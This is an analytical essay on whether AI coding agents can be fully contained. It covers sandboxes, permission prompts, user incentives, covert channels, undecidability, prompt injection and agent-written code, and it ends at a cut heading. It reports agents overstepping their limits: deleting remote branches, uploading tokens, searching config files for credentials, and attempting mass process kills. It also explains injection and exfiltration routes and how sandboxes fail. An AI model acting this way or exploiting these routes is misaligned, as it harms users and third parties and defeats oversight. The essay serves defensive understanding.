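# Agent Capability Versus Safety Restrictions: Can Coding Agents Be Fully Contained?

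## What a coding agent is and what containing it means

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read and edit files, run commands, and act on the results in a loop until it finishes a task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A coding agent can run a bad command itself, whereas a bad command from a chatbot has no effect unless someone runs it. Containing an agent means limiting what it can read, change or reach, regardless of what it tries to do. Programmers disagree about how fully an agent can be contained while remaining useful.

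A short exchange in *Agent Safehouse*, a March 2026 discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, covers most of the disagreement. The discussion was about a free Mac tool of the same name, which lets an agent write in one project directory and has the operating system block its access to most of the user's other files. A commenter posting as zmmmmm welcomed the tool and called sandboxing "THE major challenge" for agents. zmmmmm thought early adopters would run agents without protection anyway, but regulated companies and production systems never would. Another commenter, andybak, asked whether the problem might be unsolvable, because of "an irreconcilable tension between capability and safety" in which people "will always choose the former if given the choice". zmmmmm conceded that complete containment was probably out of reach, but considered the problem "solvable enough to support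 broad use cases of significant value".

Neither commenter offered evidence, though zmmmmm explained why containment is hard. Limits on files, network and programs are a start, but an agent that tests a web application in a live browser needs permissions that a traditional sandbox can't express, and an agent that can create cloud servers also needs a spending limit.

### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives the example of a developer who types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". In the first turn, the agent runs the project's tests and gets three failures. In the second, it opens auth.ts and the matching test file. It probably then edits the source files and runs the tests again to check the repair, as in a similar example in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model chooses each command after seeing the output of the previous one, and the developer types none of them.

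To run tests, a coding agent needs a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Claude Code uses the shell with the developer's own permissions. Anthropic writes, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." With the same access it uses to run tests, the agent can also install software, leave a process running in the background or delete a home directory. In a survey of sandboxing tools, the software company VirtusLab notes that harm can also be delayed. Test runners and build scripts are code in the project, and if an agent changes one, the effect may appear only days later, during ordinary work, when nobody connects it with the agent.

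To find the fault, the agent needs permission to read files. Two files may be enough for auth.ts, but nobody knows that at the start, and an agent that can read anywhere can also read browser profiles and the SSH keys that log a developer in to other machines. Reading also carries a risk that ordinary programs mostly avoid. A file, web page or tool result can contain text that the agent treats as an instruction, so it does what the text's author wants. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

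To repair the fault, the agent needs permission to write files. The risk to the project's own source code is fairly low, since Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and most projects keep their history in git, a version-control system. Work that hasn't been committed to git is at greater risk. One Hacker News commenter described Claude Code reverting a repository to restore a single file and erasing about 1,000 lines of work in several others.

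Suppose the tests fail because a library is missing. The agent needs a network connection to install it, and packages can run their own scripts during installation. An open connection also allows exfiltration, where the agent sends data somewhere its owner did not authorize. VirtusLab notes that from outside this looks like a developer's normal traffic.

If the tests need a database, or the developer wants the repair pushed to GitHub, the agent needs credentials too. Anything that can use a login token can act as the developer on that service, possibly long after the session ends. Agents also look for tokens themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens without asking. Claude Code's saved copies don't help here, because they cover files but not databases,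 online services or deployments.

Every grant in this example has an ordinary reason, which makes it hard to apply least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. Unlike a payroll program, which needs the same access every month, a coding agent has needs that change with each request and become clear only as the work goes on. One Hacker News commenter asked how anyone would define least privilege for a given workload, and another complained about tools that require the user to list every directory in advance, since "Sometimes you don't know what you need." Developers therefore tend to grant more access than the task turns out to use. The extra access doesn't help with the repair, but it increases the worst-case loss, which is the most damage the agent could do with the access it has.

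### Permission prompts, sandboxes and bypass mode

Coding agents come with two main kinds of control, and confusing them quickly leads to mistakes about containment. A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve one action before the agent takes it. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what the agent's commands can touch. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the permission mode determines whether Claude asks before an action, and the sandbox determines what the action can reach once it runs.

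Approval prompts and sandboxes fail in different ways. A prompt works only if the person reads it carefully, and after many harmless requests people start approving without looking, a habit known as approval fatigue. A sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it cannot distinguish actions the user wanted from those they didn't. Anthropic acknowledges that a sandboxed command can delete the project directory if it has write access to it.

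Many products also have a bypass mode, which lets the agent act without permission prompts. In Claude Code, this mode still stops for a few actions, such as commands it recognizes as deleting the user's home directory. Otherwise it offers "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions", and Anthropic tells users to use it only in isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access. More recently, Anthropic added auto mode, an option between prompting the user and bypassing prompts, in which a second model allows or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August.

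A coding agent can run without approval prompts and still be sandboxed. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default has no network access, works inside a sandbox usually limited to the current workspace, and follows a separate policy on when to ask for approval. The setting "never" turns off the approval prompts, while "danger-full-access" separately removes the limits on files and network. Agent Safehouse relies on the same separation, with instructions that start Claude Code in bypass mode inside the sandbox. Its creator wrote on Hacker News that the point was to run agents "on full-auto, in peace".

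That combination complicates andybak's claim. A developer who switches off the prompts inside a tight sandbox gives up oversight of individual actions but keeps containment, while one who does so on an unprotected laptop full of company credentials gives up both. A count of people using bypass mode would not distinguish between them.

Sandboxes also have to be trusted. VirtusLab argues that people can check the isolation layer but not every action an agent takes. That seems right in principle, but in practice the Hacker News commenter simonw had seen many similar tools appear within a few months and could not tell which were trustworthy. simonw said most had too little documentation and wanted readable tests as proof that they worked.

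### Why agents take harmful actions

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The list is useful because "the agent did damage" covers cases that have little in common.

The first problem is overeager behaviour, where the agent pursues the goal it was given but goes further than the user would have approved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. These cases are hard to catch because each step looks like reasonable problem-solving.

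In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent has its facts wrong. It takes a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. With prompt injection, the agent may be working competently but on behalf of an attacker. The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. In the same post, Anthropic said it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

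In a sandbox, the operating system refuses a forbidden write whether the agent attempting it is confused or hijacked, but the cause greatly affects the size of the risk. Better models should make fewer mistakes, and at least one anecdote supports this. The developer who lost 1,000 lines in 2025 reported on Hacker News in March 2026 that about three months had passed without a major incident. But an attacker who plants instructions looks for whatever still works, so one developer's three months without a major incident is very weak evidence about the risk of injection.

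In the same Hacker News discussion, a commenter posting as ptak_dev argued that sandboxing files works well against accidents but does not help against prompt injection, because the agent already holds the user's credentials when it reads the malicious file. This is true of any credential the user has given the agent, but a hijacked agent cannot leak credentials that the sandbox keeps out of its reach. The creator of Agent Safehouse answered a similar complaint on Hacker News by saying that the tool gives the agent access to nothing outside the working directory unless the user adds it.

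It could still send the project to someone outside. The creator also wished that the macOS policy language could filter outbound requests by domain, which it cannot. Another developer on Hacker News pointed out a remaining problem with any tool that wraps the whole agent, which is that the agent's own login keys have to be inside the boundary too. The risk from injection therefore depends on which secrets and outbound connections are available inside the sandbox, and a tool that limits only files addresses part of that risk.

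### The machine, the accounts and other people

People who argue about whether sandboxes work often have different losses in mind. The user's machine is the easiest thing to protect and the cheapest to replace. One Hacker News commenter rents a server for three dollars and resets it if an agent wrecks it. Containment would be nearly solved if a ruined operating system were the worst outcome.

The user's data and accounts are harder to protect. Another commenter on Hacker News asked why everybody was fixated on the hardware when the real threat was the agent's access to accounts and services. A third thought an agent was less likely to erase the laptop than to connect to a production system the developer is authorized to use and run something destructive there. The rented server wouldn't prevent that, because the command would reach the database with valid credentials. A limit on files also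 can't stop an agent with a cloud login from starting fifty servers at the user's expense, another example from Hacker News.

An agent can also affect third parties, including colleagues, customers, and strangers whose data or systems it can reach. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. In another, from Anthropic's announcement of August 2026, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have cut off training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic says its automatic reviewer blocked these actions before anything ran.

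Anthropic's scale for grading such harm follows roughly the same order. A fully reversible action in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of its entire source code, scores 10. The worst outcomes occur mostly outside the machine, where a sandbox on that machine protects least. They also affect people who never chose the agent's settings. A developer may choose to risk a laptop, but it is much less clear that they may risk a customer's records.

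### Two claims in one word

The suggestion by andybak that sandboxing may be "unsolvable" contains two claims. The first, about people, is that they will choose a more capable agent over a safer one. The second, about technology, is that any agent with enough access to be useful also has enough access to do harm, and no boundary can remove its ability to do harm while preserving its usefulness.

Containment can fail because it is technically incomplete or because developers reject the restrictions, and either problem can exist without the other. A perfect sandbox that made every task take twice as long would solve the technical problem, but most developers might still turn it off. OpenAI describes this pressure from the vendor's side, writing that a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission. Even if every developer accepted every restriction on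 offer, an agent that must push code would still hold a credential that can push bad code.

The two claims also need different evidence. Evidence of what people choose comes from their settings and from what they do when a safeguard gets in the way. Their choices can change with how much they must give up for safety, and an employer can make the choice for them. Judging what is technically possible requires arguments about what a boundary can distinguish, and the record of boundaries that held or broke.

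zmmmmm's reply deals mainly with the technical claim, and does so by lowering the bar from complete containment to containment good enough for valuable work. It names prompt injection as the "most unsolvable part" and proposes a sandbox that tightens after the agent has read something untrusted. On what people will choose, the reply is silent. The nearest thing to an answer is in zmmmmm's first comment, with its prediction that regulated companies will refuse to run agents unprotected, and it works only where somebody other than the developer makes the decision. andybak's sentence did, after all, end with "if given the choice".

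## The argument that users will choose capability over safety

andybak gave no reasons for thinking that people will always choose capability. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to run like this:

1. Restrictions on a coding agent remove abilities that its user wants.
2. The user notices a lost ability at once, but almost never notices a harm that the restriction averted.
3. The user can lift the restriction, or switch to a product without it.
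4. So restrictions erode, and over time most agents run with few of them.

Users could choose capability over safety without anyone being reckless. Earlier writers developed most parts of this argument for other technologies, and some parts apply to coding agents better than others.

### What a restriction costs

The essayist Gwern gives the fullest defence of the first premise in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which considers a broader proposal to make advanced AI safe by never letting it act. A "tool AI" would only supply answers, as Google Maps suggests a route, and people would choose which ones to carry out. An "agent AI" acts by itself. Gwern expects people to prefer agents because they want results, not advice: "we want to be at our destination without doing any driving".

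The essay's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps come to take up most of the time. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Making the program faster can at most double the speed of the whole process.

Permission prompts have the same effect. In a made-up example, an agent works for ten minutes and spends another two waiting for approvals, so removing the prompts makes the session 1.2 times as fast. If a later model does the same work in one minute, the session takes three minutes with prompts and one without, so removing them makes it three times as fast. The temptation to remove prompts therefore grows as models improve, even if the prompts stay the same.

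Gwern also argues that an agent can do anything a tool can do and more, because it can always decline to act. Likewise, an unrestricted coding agent can do everything a sandboxed one can, but it isn't necessarily more useful. Gwern's argument assumes that the agent can learn not to act where action doesn't help. The agent in Anthropic's log that deleted branches from a remote repository had not learned this well enough.

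A sandbox removes the wait for approval, but it takes time to set up and sometimes blocks work the user wanted. *Agentics*, a blog post by a developer who uses Claude Code, describes being caught between the inconvenience of approvals and that of sandboxing. The developer runs the agent in bypass mode despite knowing this is a terrible idea, after too many sessions of pressing enter every 30 seconds so that Claude could read a file. The post's slogan is "Easy, powerful, secure. Pick two." It recommends some local safeguards, including Claude Code's built-in sandbox and rules that deny access to credential files, but says that these "will always be bandaids" because the files that configure the agent sit on the same disk as the files it has to edit.

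The developer recommends using a disposable machine in the cloud and storing the real keys elsewhere. The developer's company sells such a service, so the developer has a commercial interest in recommending it. The remedy also weakens the slogan, because users who pay someone else to set up and maintain the sandbox may get something easy, powerful and fairly secure.

*Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It), an online supplement to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, says that laboratories build agents because it makes business sense and "Their users want it." That explains why agents exist, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that users want agents with no limits.

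### Harm that rarely arrives

The second premise has a precedent in ordinary computer security. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, asked why people ignore advice about passwords, suspicious links and browser warnings. The usual answers were that users are lazy or don't understand the danger. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that they are behaving rationally. Everybody who follows the advice pays for it in effort, every day, while the benefit goes only to the few who would otherwise have become victims. Advice is worth following only if

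*cost of following it < Δp × H*

where Δp is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm a victim suffers.

This test is hard to pass when attacks are rare. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, advice that stops it completely must take each user no more than 0.98 seconds a day. For phishing, where fake websites collect passwords, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim each year. At ten hours per victim, the average user loses 2.22 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the time lost to phishing.

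Users don't do these calculations, but Herley thinks their experience leads them close to the right answer. Security specialists talk about the worst case, which for phishing is about 270 times the average loss, while users respond to the average. Herley found no evidence that the warning a browser shows when it can't verify a website's identity had ever saved a single user from harm. Someone who clicks through these warnings without reading them has correctly learned that they rarely matter. A developer who has approved several hundred harmless file reads is in a similar position, though the next request may not be another file read.

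There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to coding agents. The typical harm in Herley's examples is small, about ten hours of clearing up, and he notes that banks absorbed almost all the direct losses. A coding agent's worst-case loss may be a production database. More importantly, Herley added up costs and losses across the whole population and found that the advice cost people more than the attacks did, so by his figures people as a group are better off ignoring it. He did not argue that people may save themselves effort by putting others at risk, which may be the usual case with coding agents.

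### When other people bear most of the loss

A simple model with invented figures shows what changes when other people bear most of the loss. Suppose that lifting an agent's limits saves the user $20 worth of time per session and creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious incident. An incident costs the user $50,000 and costs other people, such as customers and colleagues, $500,000.

The user's expected loss is $50,000 ÷ 10,000, or $5 a session. The gain is $20, so the user lifts the limits and is an expected $15 better off. The total expected loss is $550,000 ÷ 10,000, or $55 a session, so lifting the limits leaves everyone together an expected $35 worse off per session.

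The user hasn't miscalculated, and a better warning wouldn't change the decision. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. How much it matters depends heavily on the chance of an incident:

| Chance of an incident per session | User's expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | What a self-interested user does | Result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.50 | $5.50 | Lifts the limits | $14.50 better off |
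| 1 in 10,000 | $5 | $55 | Lifts the limits | $35 worse off |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $550 | Keeps the limits | Avoids being $530 worse off |

In the top row, the limits aren't worth keeping for anyone, which is the situation Herley described. In the bottom row, users would keep them out of self-interest. Lifting the limits starts to harm people as a group at 1 in 27,500 but doesn't start to harm the user until 1 in 2,500, so between those rates the user's interest conflicts with the group's. Nobody knows where real coding agents fall on this scale, and it surely differs between a hobby project and a hospital's database.

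In the model's middle row, the user would keep the limits if they had to bear more than 30% of other people's losses, which an employer or a court could in principle arrange. This effect of bearing losses is consistent with a laboratory experiment in *Shared losses reduce sensitivity to risk*, in which participants chose between certain and risky rewards and tolerated more risk when they believed another party would share any loss.

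The analysis so far assumes that users know the odds. In practice they learn from experience, which can mislead them. In the bottom row, the limits are worth keeping even for a selfish user, yet a developer who lifts them and runs one session per working day, about 250 a year, still has a 78% chance of a year without an incident. Most such developers would see about $5,000 of saved time and no damage, and would probably conclude they had chosen well. Here the second premise matters in its own right, because people lift limits they would keep if they knew the risk.

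The model leaves out at least one reason for caution. In the model, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 is equivalent to losing $5, but a freelancer who would be ruined by a $50,000 loss might sensibly pay much more than $5 to avoid that risk, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

### Risk compensation

Even a safeguard that users accept may do less good than its designers expect, because people who feel safer may take more risks. This effect is called risk compensation. The best-known example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of the American car-safety rules of 1966, which required seat belts and other devices. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant could find no benefit from the rules. Accidents had become less harmful but more frequent, and Peltzman concluded that more reckless driving had cancelled the gain.

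Other researchers soon disputed this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, called the conclusions unwarranted and said the data did not support the underlying theory of driver behaviour. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. Peltzman now describes his study as "a primitive piece of work" and says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect. That is hard to reconcile with Robertson's criticism of the theory itself.

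Later work on seat-belt laws mostly favours the critics. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign of compensating behaviour. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated that analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belted drivers had become more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but in most of the estimates they did not. A few alternative estimates did show an increase, so some compensation remains possible, but it looks very unlikely that riskier driving cancels out the whole benefit of seat belts.

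The evidence from computing is thinner. Jardine (2020) surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus software were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. He reads this as a possible sign of risk compensation, but antivirus software may also tell people about incidents they would otherwise have missed. *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* describes an online experiment with 4,800 participants in four countries, in which people who had bought insurance did not then behave more riskily.

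With coding agents, the most obvious form of compensation is to run more sessions. Suppose a sandbox cuts the risk per session to a tenth and users respond by running five times as many sessions. Total risk still falls by half. In the model above, the expected loss drops from $55 for one unprotected session to $27.50 for five sandboxed ones. Users would have to run ten times as many sessions to cancel the benefit, or five times as many if they also trusted the sandbox enough to give the agent access to systems where an incident would cost twice as much.

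Coding agent users may respond to added safety by taking more extra risk than drivers did. A developer can start five agents much more easily than a driver with a new seat belt can drive five times as many miles. Agent Safehouse is meant for running agents in bypass mode, so its users trade some of the added safety for autonomy from the start. A tenfold offset would still be surprising.

Even if extra use completely offset the sandbox's reduction in harm, people would still get ten times as many sessions for the same expected harm. But the user gets most of the benefit from those sessions, and other people still bear $50 of every $55 in expected losses.

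### Why "always" is too strong

In the model, users lift a limit only when it costs them more than their own share of the risk. If the chance of an incident is 1 in 10,000, a self-interested user will keep any set of limits that removes the whole risk and costs less than $5 a session. Some limits cost almost nothing. For example, a developer who wants an agent to fix failing tests loses nothing when the sandbox stops it from reading browser profiles, and so has no reason to switch that rule off.

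Gwern also claims less than andybak does. Gwern writes that "some will inevitably choose to use agents", that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, and that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse". An agent that occasionally wipes out a week's work may well count as considerably worse. Gwern is also writing partly about superintelligent systems, where "some" might be enough, because a few careless users could cause a catastrophe. The damage from today's coding agents mostly adds up user by user, so if half of a group of similar users keep their limits on, the expected harm falls by roughly half.

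People also seem to place some value on security. In a survey experiment with 1,006 American adults, reported by the Omaha World-Herald, the criminologists Travis Carter and Rachel McNealey found that convenience motivated people more than security did, at least until their personal information was at risk. In the cyberinsurance experiment, participants often chose more insurance and protection than made economic sense. Neither study involved coding agents, and the settings developers choose for themselves are better evidence, but both studies count against the claim that people always give up safety.

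Security specialists have an old joke, similar to andybak's remark, that users offered a choice between security and dancing pigs will pick the pigs every time. Herley calls this unfair because, in his view, nobody has ever offered users security, only a growing pile of advice that "promises little and delivers less". He thinks a better trade-off would have a real chance of adoption. Something similar may be true of sandboxes, since people who can't set one up haven't really turned it down. *Agentics* says that most people run powerful, insecure agents "mostly by choice", but adds that the average Claude Code user probably couldn't set up a secure sandbox.

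The third premise, that users can lift restrictions, is true for a developer working alone on a laptop but less so where an employer controls the settings.

The first premise is the weakest, because some safeguards save the user time. Suppose a sandbox lets an agent run without permission prompts, so the user keeps $17 of the $20 gained by lifting every limit. Suppose it also cuts the risk to a tenth. The user's expected loss falls to $0.50, which leaves a net gain of $16.50 a session, compared with $15 with no limits. Even a user who cared nothing about other people would therefore choose the sandbox. For the user and everyone else combined, the result is a net gain of $11.50 instead of a loss of $35.

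## The argument that complete containment is technically impossible

Users may leave a sandbox on if it saves them time, but it can still have security flaws. Unplugging the computer would contain any agent completely, so the claim that complete containment is impossible must be about agents that still do useful work. It holds that any boundary loose enough to permit useful work also allows some harm. The oldest arguments for this claim date from the 1970s and were not about AI.

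### Hidden channels

In the early 1970s, many people shared one large computer and sometimes ran each other's programs on it. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. He thought computer scientists already knew well enough how to stop such a program from reading or changing the customer's other files. Stopping the program from passing the customer's data to the program's owner was harder, and he called this the confinement problem.

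Some leaks use obvious routes, such as a file that the owner can read later. Others use what Lampson called covert channels, features of a system that nobody intended to carry information. For example, a program can vary its workload to slightly change the speed of the whole machine, and a second program can read those changes as a message. The signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the message through reliably as long as the effect isn't zero.

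Even a slow covert channel can leak a small secret. At one bit a second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in just over four minutes, while ten megabytes of source code (80 million bits) would take about two and a half years. Lampson suggested capping the capacity of covert channels as an easier alternative to closing them, for customers who can accept some leakage. Such a cap protects bulk data much better than it protects keys. The cap would have to be about one bit every 34 hours for the key to take a year to leak.

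Lampson also considered total isolation, a rule that a confined program may not call on any other program. He called it "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. He argued that a trustworthy operating system could in principle block every channel, though this might have serious drawbacks. Its designers would first have to list all the channels, and he doubted that any rigorous method could do this for a system of even moderate complexity. His argument gives good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have achieved confinement, though it doesn't prove that confinement is impossible.

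Covert channels are a fairly minor worry for most coding agents today. A covert channel needs a receiver that can observe its effects, and a hijacked agent with an open internet connection could send a key in an ordinary web request instead. Covert channels become important once the owner has closed the ordinary routes. Even then, a key that the owner keeps out of the sandbox can't leak from it.

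### Undecidability

A developer who gives an agent one permission wants to know what other permissions it could lead to. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no general method can answer this question. The paper represents permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it. In this model, the question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that lacked it.

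The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Harrison and his co-authors built a table that imitates a computer. Rights stand for the symbols in the computer's memory, each command carries out one step of the computation, and a certain right leaks only if the computation reaches its final state. A method that could always determine whether a right can leak would also solve the halting problem, so no such method can exist.

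The authors wrote that this result "should not dampen the spirits" of people trying to verify operating systems. It rules out a single method that works for every system, but people can still prove that a particular system is safe. The paper gives a method for checking systems in which each command makes only one change, which the authors admitted are "not terribly realistic". According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a specific system in the same year for which checking safety takes time proportional to the system's size.

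In practice, people misjudge permissions long before they reach this theoretical limit. In *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think*, Alderson reports often seeing accounts on staging databases, which developers use for testing, with far more permissions than they should have. An agent with such an account may be able to run programs on the database server, outside its sandbox. Someone could discover this by checking the account's permissions.

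Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the same kind of reasoning to AI, in a paper that a journal published in 2021. Their proof is short:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T that is harmless by itself, and write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful.
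3. The new program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
4. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether T stops. No procedure can do this for every program, so there is no such checker.

The usual reply is that a boundary can forbid an action without predicting whether a program will attempt it. Suppose the harmful step is deleting a database, and the sandbox has no connection to that database. The program tries to delete the database only after T stops, and the attempt fails. The database therefore survives whether or not T ever stops, so nobody needs to know which will happen. Security researchers call this kind of mechanism a reference monitor. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* describes the monitor as intervening at every event the rules cover and blocking any that would break them, based only on what the program has done so far.

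This reply is consistent with the theorem because Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm *and otherwise allows it to act*. An ordinary sandbox doesn't meet the second condition, since it would also stop the agent from deleting an old database that the user no longer wanted. The theorem therefore rules out a boundary that blocks all harm and nothing else, but not one that reliably blocks certain kinds of harm along with some useful work. The dispute about coding agents is largely about how much useful work would be blocked, which computability theory can't determine.

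The proof needs a machine that can run any program, and a coding agent with a shell already can, within the limits of its memory, so the theorem is relevant to today's agents even though they are not superintelligent. The paper also concedes that people run billions of ordinary programs without proof of their safety and are confident "for all practical purposes", but it expresses doubt that this confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. A very capable agent would be better at finding mistakes in a sandbox, but that is a separate argument from the paper's and doesn't depend on the halting problem.

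Monitors also have limits. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. Roughly, it can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point in a single run. A monitor can enforce "Don't send a message after reading this file" but not "Don't let the output depend on the secret," because one run can't show what the output would have been with a different secret. Covert channels exploit this gap. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) corrected Schneider's account, which had included some rules that no monitor can enforce.

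A monitor also needs a rule about which actions to block, and "do no harm" only describes an outcome. The same command to delete a table of records may be what the user requested or a disaster, depending on information that isn't sent to the database.

### Why prompt injection persists

Lampson's confined program might be hostile from the start, but prompt injection can make an agent switch from working for its user to working for somebody else partway through a task. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explained why this is so hard to fix by comparing it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and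 the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

Language models have no strict separation between instructions and data. A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a file as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token. Developers can label the text that came from the file and train the model to give priority to the user. Both make the model less likely to follow instructions planted in the file, but the labels are only more text for the model to interpret, and training doesn't create a firm barrier. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The model can't score the CV without reading it. Blocking suspicious phrases doesn't help much, because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless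 ways.

A low success rate for attacks is less reassuring than a low accident rate, because attackers can keep trying. If one in 1,000 planted instructions works and each attempt is independent, an attacker who plants 1,000 has a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. By contrast, a correctly used parameterised query would still block SQL injection after a million attempts.

David C concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He described a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its powers. He argued that organizations should treat injection as a residual risk, one that remains after all safeguards are in place, and that a system that can't tolerate this risk may be a poor use of a language model.

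Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) took a similar view of the company's browser agent. OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). But the company expected that finding and fixing new attacks quickly could "continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time" (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*).

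These are expert judgements about current models, hedged with words like "unlikely", and neither organization offered a proof. A future kind of model might keep instructions and data apart. But OpenAI sells agents and has a commercial reason to say the problem is solvable, so its admission carries some weight.

Making failures less likely may not reduce expected losses. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that safeguards and training had steadily made failures of its agents less likely, while the damage the agents could do kept growing with their abilities and access. It was referring to all kinds of failure, including injection. If the chance of a failure halves while the damage triples, the expected loss rises by half.

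Prompt injection is therefore a strong reason not to rely on the model to enforce its own restrictions. It is a much weaker argument against restrictions enforced outside the model, since a hijacked agent still can't read a file if the operating system denies it access. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model. These don't protect resources the agent is allowed to use, and he advises designers to assume that an attacker will do as much harm as direct access to the agent's tools allows. One proposal is to reduce the agent's privileges whenever it reads something from an untrusted source, but The Record reports that even one of the people who proposed it acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

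### Code that leaves the sandbox

Even an agent that no attacker has compromised produces code that somebody usually runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI explains that when Codex runs a command, the operating system starts it with reduced permissions, and any program the command starts has the same limits. But if the developer later runs the finished program from an ordinary terminal, it runs with the developer's permissions because the agent didn't start it.

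Lampson noticed an early form of this problem. He wrote that, besides leaking data, a program "may not perform as advertised", and he knew of no general technical remedy short of certifying the program. He was partly reassured that incorrect results leave the customer with evidence. That is less reassuring when the result is software, because a security flaw can go unnoticed in working code until an attacker finds it.

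AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 talk on OpenAI's agents notes that an agent can write vulnerable code or install a malicious package without intending harm. Alderson says people tend to think of code as either malicious or trusted, and that agents are neither. He describes a related weakness in command allowlists. A developer may allow an agent to run only the project's tests, but the agent can also write the tests, so it can use that permission to run almost anything.

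Some of this gap can be closed. Certain files in a project can make other tools run code automatically, and an agent that can't change them has fewer ways to affect the developer's machine later. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) reports that Codex protects git's metadata, one such group of files, from being overwritten. The developer can also test new code in a second sandbox. But the agent must still be able to edit the source code, and the finished program eventually needs real access, such as the ability to send money if it processes refunds.

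Someone could inspect the code before it leaves, but undecidability applies here too. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly sort all programs by any non-trivial feature of their behaviour. The reply about walls helps less here, because the program is about to leave them. Limits on the production system still help, though they can't distinguish a correct refund from an incorrect one. A reviewer can reject everything that isn't clearly safe, but this also means rejecting some good code.

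Nobody can prove that a human programmer's code is harmless either, so companies review it, test it, and keep the ability to undo a release. Agents mainly increase the amount of code. Suppose a team writes 100 serious flaws a year and review catches 90% of them, so ten get through. If agents produce ten times as much code with the same rate of flaws, 100 get through, and review would have to catch 99% to bring the number back to ten.

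This argument seems harder to rebut than those from hidden channels, undecidability and prompt injection. It holds even without an attacker or a mistake in the sandbox, because the agent's code is supposed to leave the sandbox. But no human programmer meets the standard it sets, so it is a better argument against promising complete containment than against using agents.

### Agents that influence one another

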